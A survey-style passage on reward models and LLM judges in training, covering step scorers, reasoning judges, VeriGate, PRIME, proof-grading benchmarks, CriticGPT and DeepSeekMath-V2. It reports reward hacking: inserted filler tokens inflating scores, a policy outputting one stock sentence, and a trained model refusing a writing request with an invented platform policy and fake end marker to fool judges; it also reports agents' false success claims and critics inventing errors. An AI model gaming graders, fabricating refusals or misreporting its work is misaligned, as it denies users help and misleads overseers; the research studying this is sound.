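
In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested scorers under increasing pressure. Rewording a solution hardly changed its score, as should be the case. But deleting the question lowered one scorer's rating by only 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered that scorer's rating by 0.78 but another's by only 0.15.

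They next searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The smallest scorer's average rose from 0.305 to 0.924 with 100 tokens, typically connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus" along with formatting, on problems they had not used in the search. The average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 with a larger version of the scorer, and it did not rise with a scorer that used the minimum rule.

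Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with step scores as its only reward. With the smallest scorer, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The scorer that used the minimum rule had resisted the added text, but here its reward reached the maximum within 100 training steps. Accuracy fell to zero, and the model's entire output was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

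Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain from the smallest scorer came from style. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on phrasing. The rest survived rewording, but accuracy was so low that this part of the gain can hardly have come from better mathematics. This is an extreme case, because a model this small had little chance of earning reward by solving such hard problems.

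### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that works through an answer before scoring it might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions, which have no answer key. The judges scored each response as a whole from 0 to 9, rather than scoring its steps.

The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to match its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the large model's. The two kinds agreed with the large model about equally well. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3.

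The two kinds of judge had very different effects in training. Models trained under the judges without reasoning got close to the maximum score from those judges, but the large model's scores for them eventually fell. Using bigger judges only delayed the fall. For models trained under the reasoning judges, the large model's scores rose too, which would normally count as success.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which personal habits to change to become successful. The trained model refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal, and then made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the large judge's instructions to target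 the trick, but the judge still didn't detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training, GPT-4.1, which compares responses on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative writing part, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The models that Liu and colleagues trained from two other starting points did not do as well, so the result depends partly on the model. But the high score shows that agreement between judges doesn't prove an answer is good.

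### VeriGate: step scores only when every attempt fails

Checking answers against a key would have caught most of these tricks in mathematics, but it gives no guidance when every attempt at a problem is wrong. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report in *VeriGate* that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of the problems in one standard training set, and still did on 39.9% after a full pass of outcome training.

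VeriGate uses step scores only on problems where every attempt is wrong. If some attempts are right and others wrong, the answer key alone determines the reward. This is nearly the reverse of FAPO, which uses a judge to find differences among right answers.

When every attempt fails, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that attempt:

credit for step j = score of step j + score of step j+1 + … + score of the last step

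It then subtracts the average credit over every step in every attempt from each step's credit and divides the result by the standard deviation. A step gets positive reinforcement if more good work follows from it than is usual for that problem.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick gains nothing if it raises or rescales every credit for a problem in the same way, because the subtraction and division cancel the change. The proof doesn't cover padding, which changes one attempt and leaves the others alone. If the two flawed shirt solutions, which both give the wrong answer 34, form a group, the bad tax step in the padded one gets a credit of 0.1 + 0.9 + 12 = 13.0. The average is about 7.0, so VeriGate would encourage the error in the padded solution and discourage it in the short one, where the same step gets 1.0.

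The experiments suggest that the gate does most of the protecting. The table gives average scores over six mathematics tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Use of step scores | On every problem | Only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores, as one reward per solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's credit for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The outcome reward alone scored 24.8, and an improved version of the same algorithm, also without step scores, reached 26.6. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate raised the average from 42.0 to 43.6. These gains are modest, and at least for the smaller model, the larger effect is the harm avoided by giving the answer key priority.

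### PRIME: noticing a bad derivation behind a right answer

VeriGate doesn't check whether a right answer has a sound derivation. Rules that do, such as FAPO's, need a judge that can recognize a flawed derivation even when the answer is right. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test of this ability. In their example, a model has to find the area of a circle of radius 2. It uses 2πr, the formula for the circumference, and gets 4π, which is correct only because 2πr and πr² happen to be equal when r is 2.

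Wang and colleagues started with more than 7 million problems from university textbooks and exams, removed those that were ambiguous or had doubtful reference answers, and had a range of models solve the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, the large model that Liu and colleagues used as their standard, then checked each solution eight times. Wang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which its verdicts were split. Eighteen experts labelled the remaining 2,530, once for the final answer and once for the answer and derivation together. They found that 16.98% had a right answer but a flawed derivation, which the paper calls a lucky guess.

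Judges received the reference answer and had to rule on both points. The table shows how often five of them were right, in percent.

| Judge | Final answer | Answer and derivation | Lucky guesses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 81.6 | 45.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0 | 79.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 77.3 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 75.2 | 22.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 |

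Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on answer and derivation together, at 88.6%. Most of the solutions are not lucky guesses, so these overall scores don't show how poorly some judges read derivations. CompassVerifier is nearly as good as GPT-OSS-120B at checking final answers but misses 19 lucky guesses in 20, which is not very surprising because its developers built it to compare final answers. The 45.9% for GPT-OSS-120B may be unfairly low, since the test consists entirely of solutions on which that model had contradicted itself.

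Even a judge this unreliable was useful in training. Wang and colleagues gave a reward only when the answer was right and GPT-OSS-120B also approved the derivation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.7 over seven tests, compared with 37.1 when it was rewarded for the answer alone. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 43.2 to 47.1, but the score on one broad test of graduate subjects fell from 41.3 to 31.6. Among five judges, those with higher PRIME scores generally produced better models, though five is a small sample and the better judges were probably stronger in other ways too.

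As with FAPO, a convincing derivation couldn't rescue a wrong answer, so the tricks that Tiwari and colleagues observed would not have paid.

### When the argument is the better evidence

Uesato and colleagues advise rewarding outcomes when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and rewarding the process otherwise. A measure can be reliable without being complete. For example, an assistant trained on how satisfied its users say they are might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, which would raise its ratings. An overseer who rewards each action on its own merits does not reward the assistant for the later change in preferences. When bad conduct improves the measured result in this way, judging by the result makes matters worse, so it is better to judge the steps. Judging the steps is also better for questions that a model can often get right by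 guessing, provided the judge can follow the reasoning.

Checking the answer is more reliable when the answer key is good and the problem is hard for the judge. Agrawal and colleagues' scorer separated correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on a standard set of problems, but on harder sets it gave low scores to many correct solutions. Long arguments are also harder to judge, because each extra step gives the judge another chance to object mistakenly.

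An argument check can also become less reliable the longer a model trains against it. The scorer that Cheng and colleagues built improved their model for over 200 steps, then began to reward empty answers. A second scorer can sometimes reveal this problem. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on the product of one scorer's ratings, its solutions to hard problems averaged 0.51 from that scorer and 0.03 from an independent one. But judges that had not been used to train the model also favored the refusals in Liu and colleagues' study, so an overseer without an answer key can't rely on a second scorer to reveal the problem.

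## Reading gaps generously or strictly when grading proofs

A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion, so every answer reaches it and an outcome reward would give them all full marks. The overseer therefore has to grade the argument, but nobody justifies every line of algebra, and when a step is missing, the overseer can't always tell whether the author left it out to save space or couldn't do it. An overseer using charitable reconstruction fills or repairs such gaps before grading, while one using strict grading marks only what is on the page and counts each gap against the proof.

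### The principle of charity

The generous approach comes from philosophy. Neil Wilson introduced the phrase "principle of charity" in his 1959 paper *Substances without Substrata*. He imagined a speaker who says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a Latin construction and married Boadicea. Wilson proposed that the speaker means whoever makes the most of these statements true. That person is Julius Caesar, even though he could not have married Boadicea, who lived a century later. W. V. Quine applied the idea to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). If a translation has a speaker saying something absurd, he argued, the translator is more likely to be mistaken than the speaker is to be that foolish.

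Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, applies the same principle to reasoning. People seldom state all their premises. Someone who says "It's Sunday, so the shop is closed" is assuming that the shop closes on Sundays. A reader who calls the argument invalid because that premise is unstated has misread it.

It is hard to know when to stop filling gaps, because any argument becomes valid if the reader adds the premise "if all this is true, then so is the conclusion". Robert Ennis's *Identifying Implicit Assumptions* (1982) separates the assumptions an author used from those the argument needs. Suppose a speaker says "The street is quiet, so the shop is closed". A generous reader who knows that it's Sunday could supply a much better argument for the same conclusion. But the speaker never used the day of the week, so the reader would be replacing the argument rather than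 interpreting it.

The replacement is good enough for someone who wants to buy milk, but not for training the speaker. The reward would reinforce the inference from quiet streets, which will fail the next time the streets are quiet on a Tuesday.

### One proof with three different gaps

Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 (like 5, 13 and 17) or 3 (like 3, 7 and 11) when divided by 4. There are infinitely many primes of each kind, and a proof can take the same form for both. We assume there are only finitely many primes of one kind, and use their product P to build a number N that none of them divides. The key claim is that N has a prime factor of that kind. This factor can't be one of the primes in P, which contradicts the assumption that P included them all.

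If a model writes this proof and states the key claim without justifying it, the size of the gap depends on the kind of prime and the choice of N.

For primes that leave 3 when divided by 4, the model can take N = 4P − 1, which also leaves 3. A product of numbers that leave 1 also leaves 1, so the prime factors of N can't all leave 1. The gap takes one line to fill, and most readers with some number theory would fill it without noticing.

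For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, N = (2P)² + 1 works. The key claim is true again, but it now contains nearly all the difficulty. The model would have to show that no prime q leaving remainder 3 can divide N. If q did, (2P)² would be equivalent to −1 modulo q. Raising both sides to the power (q − 1)/2, which is odd, would make (2P)^(q−1) equivalent to −1. But Fermat's little theorem makes it equivalent to 1, and these can't both hold for an odd prime. A model that omits this argument has left out nearly all of the proof's mathematics.

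The model might instead copy the first construction and take N = 4P + 1, which makes the key claim false. If the list contains only 5, then N is 21, or 3 × 7, and both factors leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The theorem is still true, and a judge can repair the proof by changing the formula to (2P)² + 1. The repaired proof has the same large gap as the previous version.

A fully generous judge passes all three proofs and a fully strict one fails all three, regardless of how much of the work the model did. A judge who considers how hard each gap is to fill would pass the first proof and fail the other two. But it is difficult to know how hard a missing step is without being able to prove it.

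### What each reading teaches

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the second version. Two prove the key claim, two state it without proof, and four try to prove it but make a visible mistake. The judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The generous judge fills in omissions but still fails proofs with visible mistakes. The table shows the resulting advantages, calculated as in the earlier examples.

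| Attempt | Generous judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Key claim proved | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Key claim left unproved | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Proof attempted, with a visible mistake | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Under the generous judge, the six attempts that tried to prove the claim have an average advantage of −0.33, while the two that skipped it have +1.00. Training therefore teaches the model to leave out the hard part, because omitting it is safer than trying. Under the strict judge, the signs reverse. The six that tried average +0.19, and the two that skipped the claim get −0.58.

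The drawback of strict grading appears in the first version, where the gap is routine. A model that loses marks for every omission will learn to justify every step, including those no reader doubts. Its proofs get longer, and the important step becomes harder to find.

Strict grading can also penalize sound but unfamiliar methods, because whether a step needs explaining depends partly on what the judge already knows. For example, a model could prove the second key claim almost immediately from standard facts about the Gaussian integers (the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers), but a judge expecting Fermat's little theorem might see only an unexplained assertion.

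### How human graders draw the line

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) needed a rule for gaps that 13 judges could apply to 5,062 proofs. Six models had written the proofs for 1,010 problems from mathematics competitions. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason.

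The rule was fairly generous about small flaws, counting a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in a competition. That allowed an easily fixed slip in a calculation, an easily settled edge case, or a skipped step that followed with little work. A proof failed if it called a step trivial when it wasn't, left out heavy algebra, or extended a pattern without proving it. If a model skipped a step it should have explained, the judges were to assume the model didn't know how to derive it.

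That last instruction is uncharitable, but it seems fair here. The researchers had told the models not to skip steps and to say openly if they were unsure of one, but the models seldom admitted doubt. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. When a model's proofs almost never include such admissions, the word "clearly" is weak evidence that a step is clear.

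Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so people can apply a written rule about gaps fairly consistently.

The corpus also shows how often models reach correct answers without a valid proof. For 112 problems with a final answer, the researchers kept only the solutions with correct answers and had people judge the reasoning. When a valid proof was also required, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. The two had similar final-answer accuracy, so an outcome reward would have scored them about the same. Some of o3's loss may reflect omitted steps rather than false reasoning, because solutions that left out too much algebra also failed under these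 rules.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale for university-level proofs. A complete proof gets 1, a proof that leaves something true unexplained gets 0.9, and a proof with a small, isolated error gets 0.75. The pass mark is 0.9, so a proof can pass with an unexplained truth but not with even a minor error. This separates the first of the prime-number proofs from the third, but it doesn't settle how to grade the second, where the unexplained truth is most of the problem.

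The researchers therefore adapted the scale to each problem. One problem is to find a path through a network that visits a given sequence of regions. The usual proof shows that the set of points reachable at each stage never becomes empty. A model that shows this but doesn't explain how to trace the path backwards still gets 0.9. A model that picks the points one at a time, without proving that a next point always exists, gets 0.5 because it has left out the reason why the method works.

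### How model judges read gaps

Gonzalez and colleagues used these scales to test seven model judges. Five models, including one of the judges, wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten fields. The 48 human experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs and passed 67.7% of them. They were instructed to give full credit for any complete proof, even one that differed from the reference solution.

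Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 90.2% of the proofs, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. Its approval therefore raised the chance that a proof was sound by the experts' standard only slightly, from 68% for a proof chosen at random to 73%. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest judge, still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. Its approval raised the chance to about 83%.

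DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', but partly because its mistakes offset each other. It passed 39.6% of flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of sound ones, which is about 13 wrong passes and 8 wrong fails in every 100 proofs. An overseer who checked only the overall pass rate would overestimate how well calibrated this judge is.

Whether the models graded too generously or too strictly depended on the field. In combinatorics, on a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's averaged 0.14 lower and Grok 4's 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted unstated steps in standard calculations with complex integrals, while the models required every step to be written out. They think the models gave combinatorics proofs credit for appearing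 rigorous.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Most models wrote good proofs in complex analysis and much worse ones in combinatorics. A judge that can't tell good proofs from bad ones will give middling scores to both, so its scores would be too low in complex analysis and too high in combinatorics, even if it were neither generous nor strict about gaps.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, by Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence for this pattern. They had experts score 435 proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7, then had o3 grade the same proofs. When o3 saw only the problem and the proof, it overscored weak proofs by 1.7 points on average. It also gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme as well.

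The judge's own ability mattered too. On problems that o3 couldn't solve well itself, it overscored proofs by 1.4 points without the extra material. It graded one proof 7 and labelled it "essentially correct". With the extra material, it identified a central inequality that fails in some cases and graded the same proof 1. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements of this kind and found that 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors.

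*REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) found the same generosity in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to give credit for incomplete outlines. On one set of competition proofs, Gemini's scores were off by an average of 2.32 points out of 7, while giving every proof the average human score would have been off by 1.87. Gemini was good at separating complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it mainly went wrong in judging how much progress the incomplete ones had made. It almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that had made no progress.

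A judge that only has to pass complete proofs may do fairly well. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs, close to the rate at which people agreed with each other. But models are worst at judging partial progress, which an overseer may also want to reward so that the model being trained learns something from hard problems.

Model judges can be too strict when they lack information about local conventions. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared o3-mini with teaching assistants in an undergraduate course, using 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same grade for the quality of the solution 87% of the time, but the model agreed with the graduates only 67% of the time. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with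 each other 93% of the time and the model agreed with either group only 33% of the time. The model usually found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the assistants did. It also took marks off for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip, and for approaches unlike the instructor's. The study covered only one question in one course.

Outside mathematics, at least one large test found that AI judges err mostly towards leniency. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Two thirds of all errors were acceptances of unfinished tasks. The judges relied heavily on the agents' own accounts. Removing the written record of an agent's thoughts and actions changed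 22.7% of the verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots. Accepting an agent's false claim that it saved a file is the same kind of leniency as accepting the word "clearly" in place of a proof.

The human labellers in that study strictly failed agents that gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the device. Under this rule, agents get no reward for lucky guesses, but they also fail if they already knew the answer.

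### Reference solutions and marking schemes

A judge who can't tell how much is missing might do better with a complete proof to compare against. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 different materials, including a marking scheme, which lists the main steps of a problem, with points for each and deductions for particular mistakes. The table shows how far o3's scores were from the experts' and whether they were too high or too low on average.

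| Material given to o3 | Average error, in points | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, and Mahdavi and colleagues found an even larger difference. Adding a similar reference solution reduced Gemini's average error only from 2.32 to 2.27 points, but having the model also divide that solution into steps and assign points to them reduced it to 1.49. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave reference solutions to judges that only had to decide whether a proof was correct, accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and any of these changes could have been due to chance.

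A reference solution shows one way to fill a gap, but not how many points to deduct for it. For the second of the prime-number proofs, a marking scheme might allot 1 point for setting up the contradiction, 5 for proving the key claim and 1 for finishing. The judge then doesn't have to decide whether the missing step is routine, because the scheme's author already has.

Mahdavi and colleagues tried two ways of assigning points. One gave more points to steps that were harder to think of, which reduces the reward for an outline that leaves out the main idea. The other gave points for intermediate results regardless of how they were proved, which protects unfamiliar methods. The first reduced the average error to 1.33 points and the second to 1.26. Combining the two methods gave an average error of 1.50, which was worse than using either alone.

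Some of this improvement may come from imitating the graders, because Ma and colleagues' experts had used the same marking schemes that o3 received. When o3 used newly generated schemes for the same problems, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote them. Both errors are still lower than with no scheme, but the original result partly reflects agreement about how to divide up the points.

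Marking schemes also don't prevent every misreading. Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 scores, with both kinds of material provided. They inspected 50 proofs on which at least two of the five scores differed from the experts' by two points or more. In some cases, the grader had treated a false statement as a missing explanation. It gave partial credit to one proof that depended on a certain expression never being negative, even though simple counterexamples refute that claim.

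In other cases, ProofGrader was too harsh. A model would try an approach that failed, then start again and find a valid proof. Human graders graded only the final proof, while ProofGrader counted the abandoned attempt against it and sometimes gave it almost no credit. Training on those scores would discourage a model from showing its false starts, or perhaps from correcting them. Such cases could be common, since a third of Yeadon and colleagues' flawed positives in physics followed this pattern.

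Telling a judge to be stricter has mixed effects. Ma and colleagues told judges either to apply the marking scheme flexibly and credit valid alternatives, or to penalize every deviation. The strict instruction brought Gemini, a lenient judge, closer to the experts' grades, reducing its average error from 1.34 to 1.23 points. But it raised the error of o3, a well-calibrated judge, from 0.96 to 1.10.

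However, the strict instruction made both judges rank proofs less accurately. Their agreement with the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini and from 0.50 to 0.46 for o3. The differences are small, and each problem had only three proofs to rank. But ranking errors matter because the training method described earlier compares answers to the same problem. Adding a point to every proof doesn't affect that comparison, but scoring a worse proof above a better one rewards the wrong answer. A stricter judge can therefore be worse for training even if its scores are closer to the correct ones.

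Gonzalez and colleagues found that a strict instruction could have little effect. When they asked GPT-5.2 Pro to penalize proofs that relied on advanced theorems without deriving them, the average difference between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.14. All seven of their judges, including the one that passed three quarters of the flawed proofs, already had a marking scheme for each problem. The judges had to give a score before any explanation, which may have made those that don't work through a proof internally first less accurate. None of the seven is still among the strongest models, so current error rates may be lower.

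Training a judge on human verdicts is another way to teach it which gaps matter. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small open model on 1,733 graded proofs, and its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. On proofs from an undergraduate competition, which were almost absent from its training data, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%. The judge may have learned what counts as routine in school competitions, which differs from what counts as routine elsewhere.

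Good grading helps pick out good proofs. When Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, the proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points. A judge that only marked proofs right or wrong chose proofs averaging 2.48, and always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. The researchers had not yet used ProofGrader to train a model, and a model in training could learn to exploit the weaknesses they found in the grader.

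### Asking the author to fill the gap

A reader of a dead philosopher has to guess what the author would have said, and reading charitably is a way to guess well. But a judge grading a model's proof can quote the missing step and ask the model to prove it, as an examiner does in an oral exam. The graders in these studies worked only from finished texts, so the studies provide little evidence of how well asking would work.

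Asking the model for the missing step would separate the three prime-number proofs without requiring the judge to know how hard that step is. For the first proof, the model should reply with one line. The second needs the argument from Fermat's little theorem, which the model may or may not be able to produce. The third has no correct reply, and trying to find one may reveal that 21 is 3 × 7. If the model then changes the formula for N, it has written a new proof, and the judge can see this more easily than if the judge had silently made the repair. Whether the model deserves some credit for conceding the point is a separate question, which also arises in debate.

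The reward still has to discourage the model from skipping the hard part. In the eight-attempt example, the model succeeded in two of the six attempts in which it tried to prove the key claim, so trying earns 1/3 on average. If the judge always asks about the gap, and the model does as well in its reply as it would have in the original proof, skipping also earns 1/3, so the model gains nothing by skipping. If the judge asks only half the time and otherwise passes the proof, skipping earns 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 2/3, so the model does better by skipping whenever it can.

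An overseer who can't ask every time could penalize failed replies more heavily. If the overseer asks half the time and a failed reply earns −1 instead of 0, skipping earns 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/3 − 2/3), which is 1/3 again. The model can nearly always fill a routine gap when asked, so leaving one barely lowers its expected reward, and it has little reason to pad its proofs.

Someone also has to choose which gaps to ask about. A critic rewarded for every gap it finds could keep demanding proofs of trivial steps, and a weak judge might not recognise a good reply. But each reply concerns a single claim and is usually much shorter than the whole proof, so the judge has less to check.

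## Paying critics and judges for right verdicts with wrong reasons

When a critic says a proof is flawed, that verdict is the critic's conclusion, and the error the critic names is the argument for it. The verdict can be right even when the named error doesn't exist. For example, the third prime-number proof fails because 4P + 1 may have no prime factor of the required kind, as with 21. A critic might instead object that P isn't a number because it is a product of infinitely many primes. This is wrong, because the proof assumes there are only finitely many such primes. An overseer who rewards correct verdicts would still give this critic the full reward.

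### A critic that always objects

Suppose 70 of 100 proofs are flawed. A critic that calls every proof flawed and makes up a reason is right 70 times. A more careful critic finds the real error in 42 of the flawed proofs, misses it in the other 28, and correctly passes 24 of the 30 sound ones. It is right 66 times, so an overseer who gives 1 point for each correct verdict rewards the careless critic more.

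If the overseer also requires critics to identify a real error whenever they call a proof flawed, the careful critic still earns 66. The careless critic earns almost nothing, except when an invented complaint happens to be true.

Verdict-only training is also poor at correcting this habit once a critic has it. If all eight critiques of a proof say "flawed", they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Checking the reasons restores a training signal on the flawed proofs. If one of the eight names the real error, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38.

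In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to write a step-by-step analysis of a mathematics solution and end with "True" or "False". Only that last word affected its reward. About 75% of the solutions were wrong, and the critic soon called nearly every solution false. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) recommends the same balance.

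With 50 flawed proofs and 50 sound ones, the careless critic would score 50 and the careful one, with the same error rates, would score 70. But balancing the data doesn't make the reward depend on the critic's reasons. A critic that guessed from a proof's style whether it was flawed, and guessed correctly 75% of the time, would score 75 even if it invented the errors it reported.

A model that repairs programs can learn to treat correct programs as broken, even if it never gives verdicts. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained a model only on broken programs and rewarded it when the repaired version passed its tests. In tests on 200 correct programs, the share the model left unchanged fell from 30.8% to 20.5% during training.

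### CriticGPT: more real bugs, more invented ones

Invented errors were already a known problem in 2024, when OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each critique caught the inserted bug and whether it invented problems or made trivial complaints. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, then trained the critic to score well on that model.

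The contractors could check the critic's reasons against the inserted bugs. They agreed with each other less when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. But critiques that made more claims were more likely to identify a real bug and also more likely to include a false one. Models that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more.

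McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also invent more. The researchers didn't know which bonus size would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate and expensive round of training. They could improve the trade-off by letting contractors edit the critic's comments. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, though people working without the critic invented the fewest.

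They also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person found it serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of these answers. The critic was therefore useful, although most of its reports didn't lead to a much lower rating.

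### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking whether reported errors exist

In November 2025, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek described a way to reward a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. They first had experts score proofs for competition problems, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

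They then trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. Its reward was:

verifier reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier earns 1 for also scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and nothing for scoring it 1. The problems the verifier lists don't affect the reward, so it could make up all of them and still earn full reward for the right score.

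To prevent this, experts graded the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers used these grades to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became:

verifier reward = format × score accuracy × analysis quality

Score accuracy is the bracketed part of the earlier formula, and analysis quality is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the formula multiplies them, a verifier that gives the right score but gets 0 for its analysis receives no reward.

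On proofs held back from training, the average analysis quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. The verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before, so training it to give better-rated reasons didn't make its verdicts worse.

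The researchers used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. They had noticed that models asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore asked for both and rewarded both:

writer's reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

self-assessment = score accuracy × analysis quality

Here the verifier gives the proof score, and score accuracy measures how close the writer's score for its own proof is to the verifier's score. The table shows the reward in five cases, assuming that an honest analysis gets a quality grade of 1 and a false claim of success gets 0.

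| Proof | Writer's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (1) | Sound | 1.00 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | Names the errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | Claims it is sound | 0.38 |
| Fatal error (0) | Names the error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error (0) | Claims it is sound | 0.00 |

Admitting an error adds 0.24 in both cases. The admission doesn't reduce the writer's reward, because the verifier scores the proof separately. Fixing the error adds more reward than admitting it, so training encourages the model to find and repair errors before finishing.

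The final system solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real errors in its proof. These results also relied on a search over many proofs, so they don't show how much the check on reasons contributed.

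### Proofs rejected for the wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reject flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Experts marked the errors in 888 university-level proofs written by models. The researchers then scored 11 judges on their verdicts alone, and again on whether their reasons also agreed with the experts'. The table shows the percentage of flawed proofs that each of four judges rejected.

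| Judge | Rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

The average drop across all 11 judges was 12.3 points. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons, compared with about 8% of Claude's. But GPT-5.5 also found the real errors in many more proofs, a trade-off similar to CriticGPT's.

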